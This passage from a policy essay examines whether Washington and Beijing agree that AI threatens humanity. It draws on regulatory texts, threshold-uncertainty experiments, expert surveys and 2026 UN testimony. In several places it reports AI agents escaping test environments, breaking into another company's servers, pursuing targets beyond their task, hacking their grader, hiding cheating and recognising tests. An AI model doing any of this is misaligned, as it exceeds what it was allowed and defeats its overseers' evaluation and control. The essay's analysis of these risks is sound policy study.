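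The evidence that Beijing's concern is sincere is that much of the discussion is in Chinese and addresses Chinese officials and engineers. TC260 first raised loss of control two years before American executives' warnings dominated the news in the autumn of 2026. A party that has spent decades trying to prevent rival centres of power also has an obvious reason to fear AI it cannot control. This fear would be sincere even if the Party worried more about its own survival than humanity's.

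Both motives can operate at once, and most of what Beijing has done so far is consistent with either. Certain actions would be much easier to explain by one than by the other:

- **Stopping a Chinese model.** If regulators delayed a leading company's product because it failed a test for loss of control, while American companies were free to release theirs, they would be paying a real price. China has nearly 1,000 large language models, according to Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, so a consistent policy would take considerable effort.
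- **Treating Chinese accidents like American ones.** After OpenAI's models broke into another company's servers in July 2026, Zhong Yan (2026), in *Who Should Take the Blame for AI's Possible Loss of Control?*, blamed America's light regulation on *Qiushi*'s website. In August a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, got around the restrictions of a British test environment. Equal candour about such cases would suggest that the danger matters more than the chance to criticise a rival.
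- **Accepting outside checks.** A government that only wanted to look responsible would sign declarations but keep foreign inspectors away from its laboratories. Refusing inspectors would prove less, since even a frightened government might fear spies.
- **Keeping the same position after catching up.** If Chinese companies took the lead and Beijing still wanted common rules, positioning by the weaker side could no longer be the reason.

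Americans could apply the same tests to their own government, which has not stopped a model over loss of control either. In the rough model given earlier, each government's estimate of *q*, the chance that the other cheats, depends more on such actions than on speeches. China has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023, although they deal mostly with what chatbots may say, but Trump told CBS in November that China had no restrictions on AI. If he does not know about those rules, statements from Beijing are unlikely to reassure him.

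### Whether the two sides mean the same thing by safety

Even sincere statements may refer to different dangers. Ruiyi Guo and Bodong Zhang tested this in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (January 2026) by mapping how words cluster in official texts from the United States, the European Union and China between 2023 and 2025. The texts included Biden's AI order, the EU's AI Act and China's Global AI Governance Initiative.

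They moved a window of 15 words through each set of texts and recorded which terms appeared together. To find terms linked by more than chance, they used a measure called normalised pointwise mutual information:

*NPMI(x, y) = ln[p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y))] / −ln p(x, y)*

Here *p(x)* is the share of windows that contain the word *x*, and *p(x, y)* is the share that contain both words. A score of 0 means the words appear together as often as expected by chance, and 1 means they always appear together. Guo and Zhang also measured which words were linked to the most other words, and which were linked to other well-connected words.

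| | Closest companions of "safety" | Terms at the core of the network |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Health (0.52), security (0.32) | Conformity assessment, notified bodies (the organisations that certify products) |
| United States | Robustness (0.38), reliability (0.34) | Education, employment, finance |
| China | Stability (0.24), evaluation (0.23) | Generated content, labelling |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments are regulating different things under one name. In their account, Europe certifies a product, America improves a system's performance, and China manages a part of society that must stay orderly. They call this "structural incommensurability" and argue that it would obstruct cooperation even between governments that wanted it.

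The American result appears to rest on a single use of one word. The window moves one word at a time, so each use of a word falls into about 15 windows, and "robustness" appears in only 15 windows of the American texts. "Stability" appears in 135 Chinese windows, or roughly nine uses, and "health" appears in 975 European ones, or roughly 65 uses. The European finding is therefore much firmer than the other two.

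The Chinese terms are also hard to interpret. *Anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so it will appear in more contexts than either English word. Guo and Zhang take "stability" to mean social order, but China's 2023 rules on generative AI also call for companies to provide "safe, stable and continuous" service, where "stable" refers to reliability. Guo and Zhang acknowledge further limits, including that official texts may differ from what regulators do.

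The study's broader point is still plausible, because Chinese AI rules do concentrate on content and American ones do not, but it concerns ordinary regulation. In all three sets of texts, none of the words most closely associated with "safety" has to do with machines escaping control, so we can't tell from the study whether Washington and Beijing would recognise that danger as the same one.

### A short list of extreme risks

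The case for convergence starts with these extreme dangers and does not cover ordinary regulation. GCSP's list of four shared risks, which include cyberattacks and loss of control, comes from a July 2026 report by the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank.

Another part of the argument is that Chinese and American tools for governing AI are similar. China's TC260 has set out a special tier for advanced models, with a computing threshold close to the one in the draft Great American AI Act. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, has worked with the consultancy Concordia on a framework that requires tests for extreme risks before release. Chinese frameworks, like some American state laws, call for rapid reporting of serious accidents. GCSP compares this with civil aviation and nuclear safety, where states began with narrow, practical measures and added to them later.

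This is good evidence that experts and officials worry about similar things. It is weaker evidence about leaders, because it mixes laws with unpassed bills, advisory standards and the voluntary policies of laboratories. Among the listed risks, agreement is easy on biological weapons but harder on mass manipulation, because Beijing treats control of online content as part of safety, while Vance has objected to AI censorship.

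GCSP calls loss of control the most debated of the four risks and the hardest to define. Yet it matters most for framing AI as a threat to all humanity, because it is the only one of the four that could come from either government's own best models. The difficulty of defining it also helps reconcile convergence with Guo and Zhang's argument, because governments can agree on which disasters to avoid and still lack a common way to judge whether a particular model makes one likely.

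### The two capitals compared

| Question | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Is the danger real? | Officials plan for dangerous models, while Trump moves between "hoax" and cautious concern | Officials plan for loss of control but expect to be able to govern AI |
| What is threatened? | Mainly the American lead and American infrastructure | Mainly social order, development and national security, with human survival in some texts |
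| Who is to blame? | China, rogue actors and sometimes American companies | American export controls and light regulation, and criminals |
| What should be done? | Stay ahead, test models voluntarily and keep them from rogue actors | Pass laws, set standards, work through the United Nations and end export controls |

The two capitals come closest to agreeing on whether the danger is real. Officials in both have written about models that might deceive people or resist control. Their tone differs, though. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) finds that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. This view takes the danger more seriously than calling it a hoax does, but it resembles the confidence Uchaev and Kvartalnov warn about, that AI can be managed permanently.

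The two capitals disagree most about who is to blame. Each can point to real conduct by the other, such as American export controls or the cyber operations that American officials attribute to China. But if the danger comes from a rival's behaviour, it is the rival who has to change. Qing Yuan accuses unnamed countries of stretching national security too far in AI, and most readers in Washington would understand this to mean the United States.

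Both governments accept testing, some reporting of accidents and human involvement in military decisions as remedies for AI risk, and both refuse to slow AI development. Trump was wrong to suggest that China wanted no new rules for AI, though he was close to the truth if he meant that Beijing did not want to stop AI's progress.

### The score for agreement

The condition that the leaderships agree is **partly met**, towards the lower end. To meet it fully, both leaders would have to tell people at home that AI threatens all of humanity. Xi comes closer than Trump, because he has told senior Chinese officials that the risks are unprecedented and has insisted on human control both at home and abroad. But the explicit warnings about survival come from a standards committee and a journal, and Xi has not publicly adopted them. Trump has moved between dismissing the danger and accepting some guardrails.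 A score of "not met" would be too low, given Trump's concessions and Xi's steadier position. If Trump returned to outright dismissal, the score should fall to "not met" even if Xi's position stayed the same.

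## Whether scientists must agree before states act

Leaders who oppose limits on AI can point to scientists who think the danger is exaggerated, and leaders who favour limits can point to scientists who fear human extinction. But experts can disagree about four separate questions:

- **Whether AI could cause a catastrophe.** Some researchers think machines will never escape human control.
- **How likely a catastrophe is.** Published estimates run from under 0.01 per cent to over 95 per cent.
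- **By what route it would come.** Terrorists might use a model to design a virus, or a model might copy itself to computers that nobody supervises.
- **At what point it would become unavoidable.** Beyond some level of capability, people might no longer be able to correct their mistakes.

Governments can act without answers to all of these questions, as they did over the ozone layer in 1987. Laboratory experiments suggest that uncertainty about the point of no return harms cooperation far more than uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be.

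### Experiments with a hidden threshold

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012) describes a game that the economists Barrett and Dannenberg designed to compare these kinds of uncertainty. They had climate change in mind but did not tell the players. They sorted 400 students at a German university into groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on poker chips for the group, up to ten at 10 cents each and up to ten more at €1 each. Each member received 5 cents for every chip the group bought. But if the group bought too few chips, each member lost about €15, which stood for the catastrophe. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged a number of chips, though they did not have to keep their pledges.

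Half of the groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips. The others knew only that it lay between 100 and 200, and a computerised spinning wheel picked the threshold after they had bought their chips. In half of the groups of each kind, the size of the loss was uncertain and could be anything from €10 to €20.

Of the 20 groups that knew the threshold, 18 avoided the loss, including all ten that didn't know the size of the loss. None of the 20 groups that had to guess the threshold avoided the loss, and they bought fewer than 80 chips on average.

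The prices explain why. Suppose the threshold is 150 and nine students have each bought 15 chips. If the tenth also buys 15, she pays €6 and the group is safe. If she buys none, she saves €6 but loses €15 and the 75 cents her chips would have paid her, so she has no reason to let the others down. Economists call this a coordination problem, because everyone wants the same outcome and only needs confidence that the others will do their part. A student who expects nobody else to buy chips has little reason to buy any, since she cannot reach 150 alone.

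If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, no single chip is decisive, but each extra chip within that range lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. That reduction is worth 15 cents to each student, and the chip also pays each of them 5 cents. The buyer of an expensive chip spends €1 to gain 20 cents, although the group as a whole gains €2. Everyone would be better off if all ten bought as many chips as they could, but each does better by free-riding on the others' purchases.

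More generally, a student has reason to do her share of the buying if

*X / (Qmax − Qmin) ≥ c − b*

Here *X* is the loss, *Qmin* and *Qmax* are the lowest and highest possible thresholds, *c* is the price of an expensive chip, and *b* is the amount its buyer gets back. With a loss of €15, cooperation should survive only if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than about 16 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg tested this prediction in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014) by comparing five ranges, with 100 students in each.

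| Possible threshold | Groups that made sure of avoiding the loss | Students who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Cooperation and honesty both broke down about where the formula predicted. In the rough model of a government's choice, an uncertain threshold lowers *r*, the share of the risk that any given limit removes, and raises *q*, the chance that the other side cheats.

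Doubt about whether the catastrophe would happen is less damaging. When the threshold is known, a student who contributes her share gives up €5.25, net of what her chips pay her. That would still be worthwhile on average if missing the threshold led to the €15 loss only 40 per cent of the time. For a loss as large as human extinction, a far smaller probability would justify a considerable sacrifice.

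Scientists might make cooperation more likely by narrowing the estimated range for the threshold as the danger approaches, but later experiments give this only limited support. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, had groups of six play for ten rounds and warned some of them halfway through. A warning that located the threshold to within 10 per cent more than doubled the chance of avoiding the loss, though many groups still failed. A warning accurate to within 30 per cent had no clear effect.

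*Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, by Hurlstone, White and Newell, reports a larger experiment with 750 people. Uncertainty about the threshold did not reduce contributions when reaching the expected threshold took half of the players' money, but it did when that took three quarters. States may therefore be able to agree on cheap precautions without knowing where the danger begins, but find it much harder to agree on expensive ones.

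Governments differ from the students with poker chips in at least two ways. The United States and China each hope to gain from being ahead in AI, which makes restraint harder for them, whereas no student could profit from another's loss. But each student received only a tenth of the benefit of her own chips. Two dominant powers would each receive a much larger share of the benefit of their own restraint, so they should be less tempted to free-ride.

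Governments can also change the incentives. Barrett wrote in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that when countries know where a catastrophic threshold lies, "nature herself enforces an agreement". When they don't, a treaty needs its own penalties, such as the Montreal Protocol's ban on trading CFCs with countries that hadn't joined.

### What the official assessment found

The International AI Safety Report is the closest thing to an official scientific assessment of AI. It was commissioned by the governments that met at Bletchley in 2023 and is chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist whose work helped to create modern AI. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026. Its advisory panel has one member nominated by each of 29 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the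 OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026).

According to AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the experts concluded that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities needed for a full loss of control but were improving in relevant areas. They also warned that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so developers may miss dangerous abilities before release. Computer Weekly reported that the experts were highly uncertain about how AI would develop and which safeguards would work. They therefore treated loss of control as a serious possibility but did not identify the point at which it would begin.

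As Inside Privacy points out, the experts made no specific policy recommendations. This makes their work easier for governments with opposing policies to accept, but leaves each government to decide how much evidence is enough. Their judgement of current systems is also ten months old. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, taking about 17,600 actions over five days.

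### What surveys of experts can tell governments

In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems. A researcher might support slowing down to allow more time to deal with job losses or fraud, without believing that extinction is likely.

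Even "catastrophe" can mean different things. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts estimated in September 2025 how much harm various AI risks would do within five years. They divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity. The top level, "catastrophic", began at $100 billion in financial losses, which a bad enough cyberattack could cause without threatening humanity's survival.

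Two older surveys are still the most cited, and they seem to contradict each other. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of researchers on the pace and effects of AI progress. *What are AI researchers worried about?*, by O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, appeared in March 2026 but uses answers collected in the summer of 2024.

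| | Grace and colleagues | O'Donovan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How likely is AI to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species"? | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" |
| Researchers included | 2,778, about 15% of those invited | 4,260, about 4% of those invited |
| Result | Median answer 5%, mean 16.2% | 3% named existential risk |

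A researcher could give both typical answers without contradiction. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 per cent may still worry most about criminals using AI, the most common answer in 2024. Another 4 per cent of the researchers that year named the difficulty of aligning or controlling AI. That concern overlaps with existential risk, so the 3 per cent figure probably slightly understates how many worry most about existential risk.

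Critics think the 2023 question suggested the idea of extinction to respondents. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, declined an invitation to take part after reading the questions. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, replies in its *FAQ* that the invitation did not mention risk, and that researchers who had thought little about the subject also gave a median of 5 per cent. This is a good reply to the suspicion that worried people were overrepresented, but a weaker one to Dietterich's complaint, because people who have barely thought about a question are the most likely to take a hint from its wording.

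Who is asked matters at least as much. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an average answer of about 50 per cent when the organisers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience nearly the same question.

Neither large survey established where researchers thought the point of no return lay. Experts also disagree about how many countries and companies an agreement would have to cover. In a 2026 Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) survey of 350 experts, 46 per cent expected only a few actors to be able to build the most advanced AI in 2035, and 54 per cent expected dozens. A deal between Washington and Beijing would cover most of the danger if only a few actors can build such systems, but much less of it if dozens can.

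### Those who warn and those who doubt

Bengio addressed the UN Security Council in September 2026, alongside the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. He argued that the companies admit their products could cause a catastrophe but have no convincing way to prevent it. As evidence, he cited AI agents that had escaped containment, launched cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide cheating, and called the dangers "real and imminent", Stanciuc reported.

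Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, argues that a capable AI system may seek control even if nobody told it to, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more control over one's surroundings. He also points out that there are few examples of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which compiled estimates from secondary sources, lists Hinton's probability of disaster as 10 to 20 per cent and Bengio's as 20 per cent.

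People inside the AI companies have issued similar warnings. In July, 1,171 employees of leading companies wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) of a real risk that AI would advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control it. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in September Paul Christiano, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, and that leading AI scientists backed him. That month CBS News also reported a numerical estimate from an Anthropic researcher in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). These employees know the newest models better than outsiders do, though they work for companies that benefit when their products seem powerful.

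Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, is the best-known doubter among AI's founders. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists his estimate as below 0.01 per cent. He has argued that language models do not understand the physical world and cannot really plan, and that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. He expects engineers to make AI safe the way they made jet engines safe, by improving the design as they go.

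The attack on Hugging Face weakens LeCun's point about planning, since agents that can spend five days breaking into another company's systems can plan well enough to be dangerous. It does not refute his point about motives, because nothing suggests the agents wanted power. But Hinton's argument doesn't require them to want it, since a system pursuing an ordinary goal, such as a high test score, can do harm if breaking the rules helps it reach that goal.

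Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, dispute a different step in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They accept that AI may prove as important as electricity but expect it to spread slowly, because hospitals, courts and companies take decades to reorganise around a new tool. They argue that a clever system still needs access and resources to do damage, which people can withhold. They would rather make society more resilient, for example by improving cyberdefence, than restrict AI to a few trusted developers, which they warn would concentrate power and create new weaknesses.

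The response to the Hugging Face attack partly supports them, since investigators reconstructed the agents' actions and OpenAI paused some of its development. Their argument is less convincing for AI that improves AI. A laboratory can automate its own research without waiting for hospitals or courts to change, and *Pacing the Frontier* reported that leading companies believed they were close to doing so.

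Even people who fear the same outcome describe different ways it could happen. Dean Ball, who leads work on long-term strategy at OpenAI, imagined agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Guarding models against theft would do little to stop such agents, but it might stop a terrorist from getting a model. Governments that disagree about how the outcome would happen can therefore each choose the remedy that is least burdensome to them.

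### How both sides use disagreement

Because some scientists will always disagree, a government that wants to keep building AI can ask for more research indefinitely. Governments demand much less proof when the danger comes from a rival. The United States, for example, began restricting chip sales to China in 2022 without waiting for researchers to agree on what advanced AI would be able to do.

More agreement among scientists would not remove every objection either. When American companies called for a slowdown in September 2026, Axios reported that the Trump administration answered, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause". That objection does not depend on whether scientists agree about the danger. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 61 per cent of the American national security leaders surveyed by the Institute for Security and Technology earlier that year already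 thought the risk of an AI catastrophe had reached the level they would set as a limit on pushing for American leadership.

Other critics cite the disagreement to argue that the alarm is unfounded. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and found many bold claims with little evidence. Some of the papers' arguments required machines to become conscious, and few papers considered the companies, power supplies and politics that any AI depends on. Bareis and colleagues argue that this speculation distracts regulators from present harms, such as the power of large technology companies and the use of AI in policing vulnerable groups.

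Their criticism is useful because it makes those who warn of the danger spell out their assumptions. But they searched for papers in September 2024, nearly two years before the attack on Hugging Face. They also considered only articles in two academic indexes, while much technical work on AI safety appears first elsewhere. Weak arguments in those papers do not show that the danger is small.

Both sides also stretch the evidence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, claims a "broad consensus" that catastrophe is a significant threat. It relies partly on the 2023 survey, in which 38 per cent of researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, but most saw a smaller chance. On the other side, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*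 summarises the 2024 survey. Its title is based on the 3 per cent who named existential risk as their greatest worry, but that figure does not show how many others were also concerned about it.

Short statements can hide disagreement too. In 2023 hundreds of scientists and executives signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence ranking the danger alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They could all sign it while disagreeing about how likely extinction was, how it might happen and how to prevent it. The statement worked as a warning, but it contained nothing specific for negotiators to agree on.

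### Why nobody can plot the danger on a graph

Scientists could measure ozone loss above a single Antarctic station and compare it from year to year. Climate negotiators can follow the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air. AI has no equivalent measure, and each obvious candidate has a serious flaw.

Test scores measure what a model can do, not how dangerous it is, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in real use. Computing limits, such as the 10²⁶ calculations in Biden's order, measure how much computing goes into a model, but developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with less of it. Counts of accidents depend on who reports them. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models reached other organisations' real systems during tests, and a rise in such disclosures might mean models are becoming more dangerous or that companies are becoming more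 honest.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, an international research agenda published in July 2026, lists assessing loss-of-control risk among the problems to work on. Until researchers solve this problem, people can learn from an escaped agent that the danger exists, but not how far away the point of no return is. That kind of imprecise warning did not help the players in the 2025 experiment.

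Governments could set a threshold themselves, for example by agreeing that no AI system may design its successor without human approval. Both sides would then know what counted as cheating. But Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that climate negotiators wanted scientists to set their threshold because a political one would not be credible. A government that doubted the threshold marked a danger would be tempted to cross it, so the agreement would need inspections and penalties to deter violations in place of the fear of catastrophe.

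### The score for scientific certainty

The condition of scientific certainty is **partly met**. It requires the scientific bodies that the great powers trust to agree that the danger is real and to agree on how it would arise. The International AI Safety Report and China's standards committee, TC260, both treat loss of control as a serious possibility. But neither has settled how likely it is or how it would happen, and prominent scientists still doubt that it will happen.

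Ozone received the same score in 1987, and governments agreed to binding cuts anyway, so scientific uncertainty does not rule out action on AI. But each cut in CFCs reduced the damage and substitutes were cheap, so negotiators did not need to find a point of no return. Uncertainty about that point is a greater obstacle for AI if the only effective limits are expensive.

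## How near a danger must seem, and acting before harm is visible

Governments that wait for scientists to locate AI's point of no return may be too late to do much about the danger. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they cannot yet tell what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, companies, workers and armed forces depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. His example was the car. In the early 1900s a British royal commission worried most about the dust that cars raised on unpaved roads. When traffic deaths and pollution became obvious problems, whole cities already depended on driving.

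A dangerous technology is easiest to limit before it has hurt anyone, so governments would have to act on a forecast. Scholars call this problem the Collingridge dilemma. People rarely give up something valuable because of a forecast unless the harm seems close.

### Too early and too late

In *A theory of international technology regulation*, Rabitz, a political scientist at Vilnius University, applies similar reasoning to relations between states. He argues that uncertainty about a new technology and states' unequal capacities prevent strong agreements early on. This obstacle shrinks with time, but society also organises itself around the technology, which limits what an agreement can change. If he is right, the best time for an agreement is somewhere between these early and late stages, and it may not last long.

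Late action can still work when the dangerous technology has a substitute. Industry had used CFCs for more than fifty years when governments limited them in 1987, but refrigerators could run on other chemicals. A country that relied on advanced AI to write its software and defend its networks would have no such substitute.

AI already has some of the disadvantages of both stages. Scientists still disagree about the danger, as they usually do when a technology is new, yet dependence on AI is growing quickly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei noted that in only four years models had gone from struggling with a single line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. He compared the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, a talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree.

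Collingridge himself advised relying less on forecasts and keeping technologies easy to correct. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends something similar for AI. It wants the United States to use its talks with China to write joint guidelines for managing rapid gains in capability and to prepare ways of verifying that both sides follow them. Neither government would have to limit anything yet, but both could impose limits faster if they later decided to. The weakness is that governments can go on preparing indefinitely.

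### How the bomb became permanent

*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in*, published in the *European Journal of International Relations* in January 2026, uses the Collingridge dilemma to explain why states built nuclear weapons and still have them. In the 1940s, neither Truman nor Stalin was fully convinced by the case for international control. By the time more people accepted the danger, governments had built their defences around the bomb.

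The article also notes that many people believe nuclear weapons make major wars less frequent. If so, the weapons replace a serious danger with a rarer and much worse one. Every peaceful year then looks like proof that deterrence works, but we would expect the same peaceful years if deterrence were going to fail decades later.

The article draws on Cold War and more recent opinion surveys in which people feared nuclear war but ranked it low among their country's problems. In 1986 the sociologist Howard Schuman and his colleagues explained that unemployment and inflation were already hurting people, whereas nuclear war seemed distant and beyond their control.

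A warning with a near date could correct people's sense that the danger is distant, but it would not make them feel less helpless and might make them feel more so. In June 1982 about a million people marched in New York against the arms race, although nobody had used a nuclear weapon in war for 37 years. Relations between the superpowers were bad, and the marchers made a simple demand for a freeze on new weapons. People can evidently become alarmed before a disaster if they think it may come soon and someone offers them a remedy.

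Superintelligent AI may differ from the bomb in how long the danger lasts. Bostrom distinguishes "state risks", which build up for as long as humanity stays in a dangerous situation, from "transition risks", which end once humanity has passed through a change. Nuclear war is a state risk. Many writers treat superintelligence as a transition risk, because the worst danger should be over if people learn to control it. The article questions this view, because controlling AI may be more like curing all disease than curing polio, and success may not last.

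In a 2025 book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two writers who expect superintelligence to kill everyone, compare AI companies to people climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung pays five times as much as the one below, but the top rung explodes and kills everybody, and no climber knows which rung that is. The exploding rung resembles the hidden threshold in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, except that the climbers earn money by moving towards it.

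### Why each leader can wait

Suppose a technology has a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year. The chance that it does so at least once in *n* years is

*1 − (1 − 0.02)ⁿ*

Over a four-year term this comes to about 8 per cent, and over fifty years to about 64 per cent. A president who imposed a costly limit would face the political damage at once, but most of the safety would benefit people living under later presidents. Leaving the problem to the next president adds only about 8 per cent to the risk, but if twelve presidents in a row did so, the total risk would be about 62 per cent.

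Waiting is rational in this example only for a leader who cares mainly about one term in office. An 8 per cent chance of catastrophe is far higher than passengers would accept on a flight. Leaders may also hope that their successors will have better remedies. That hope is sometimes justified, since CFCs were easier to replace in 1987 than in 1980. But according to the Collingridge dilemma, acting usually becomes harder the longer leaders wait.

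The calculation changes if the danger is growing. If the yearly risk started at 2 per cent and doubled each year, it would reach 16 per cent in the fourth year, and the risk over the whole term would be about 27 per cent. These figures are only illustrations, but the people who raised the alarm about AI in September 2026 did say that the danger was rising fast enough to become severe while current leaders were still in office.

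### The warnings of September 2026

AI companies had issued warnings all summer, but one employee's resignation got more attention than either Anthropic's or Sam Altman's. The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Anthropic called in early June for developers to slow down or suspend their work, and that Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in late July that developers might have to hold back voluntarily.

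On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. According to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that the company did not yet have a plan.

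Coxon was probably not talking about extinction to make AI products seem powerful, as sceptics have long suspected AI companies of doing. He was leaving his company and accusing it of recklessness as it prepared to sell shares to the public. But his posts are better evidence of what his colleagues believed than of whether they were right.

Four days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for companies to improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He was also alarmed by the July attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents went after targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that graded them.

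Amodei acknowledged that the attack had hurt nobody and done little economic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned than this one, could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought the damage might reach hundreds of billions of dollars and would grow further if AI became more powerful without better safeguards.

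The earliest date in this warning, March 2027, is for an economic disaster, not extinction, a distinction readers could easily miss in the same week as Coxon's posts. With a date so close, politicians cannot leave the problem to their successors, but if September 2027 passes quietly, critics will call the warning a false alarm. They would be partly mistaken, because Amodei wrote about what could happen, and precautions might be the reason it did not.

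His explanation of why the time had come closely follows the logic of the Collingridge dilemma. He wrote that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to deceive or cheat in ways researchers could usefully study. He compared studying them to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Current models do show such faults, so he thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. But a developer could argue every year that it is too early to pause, since next year's models will always be more informative.

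Amodei proposed three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, which Anthropic would accept whatever its rivals did. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Altman agreed on the need to slow down and also promised to admit evaluators. Elon Musk, whose company rents computing capacity to Anthropic, wrote "Dario is right". The investor Chamath Palihapitiya replied that Amodei wanted to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic.

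### The Security Council session

On 23 September Amodei and Altman took their warnings to the UN Security Council, at a meeting that France had called. Amodei said that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", and Altman said "We could lose control of the future to AI" (Borenstein and Peltz, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, 2026). Altman also reminded the Council that rival countries had sometimes cooperated when faced with a powerful new technology (BNN Bloomberg, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026). Bengio called AI an "unprecedented threat" and said that companies felt locked in a race (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*).

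Amodei, Altman and Bengio made requests that were much milder than their warnings. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, a way for states to test advanced models and verify one another's commitments, and common safety tests with alerts about serious incidents. Altman and Bengio also asked for shared reporting of incidents. Altman went furthest when he said that companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they could keep it safe, but he did not ask the Council to enforce this.

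Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, was the least alarmed of the speakers, although his company had been the victim in July. He said the biggest risk was unequal access to powerful AI, both between attackers and defenders and between a few countries and everyone else. He also warned against basing decisions on science-fiction imagery. Hugging Face hosts openly available models, so tight restrictions would hurt its business, but its experience in July also gave him good reason to want defenders to have strong tools.

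The governments' replies, as Borenstein and Peltz and Xinhua's Chinese-language report described them, differed widely.

| Country | Speaker | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Michael Kratsios, White House science adviser | Worries about control are no reason to pause AI or create new global governance; allies should share the benefits |
| China | Fu Cong, ambassador to the UN | Countries should give equal weight to development and safety, and work together |
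| Britain | Ed Miliband, foreign secretary | The companies are right, and Britain will seek a single set of global safety standards when it leads the G20 in 2027 |
| France | Jean-Noël Barrot, foreign minister | AI should not advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it |
| Russia | Deputy ambassador to the UN | Human control comes first, but each state should decide how to ensure it |

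Britain accepted the warnings most fully, but a British limit would do little by itself because American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models. The United States, which had the most to give up, refused.

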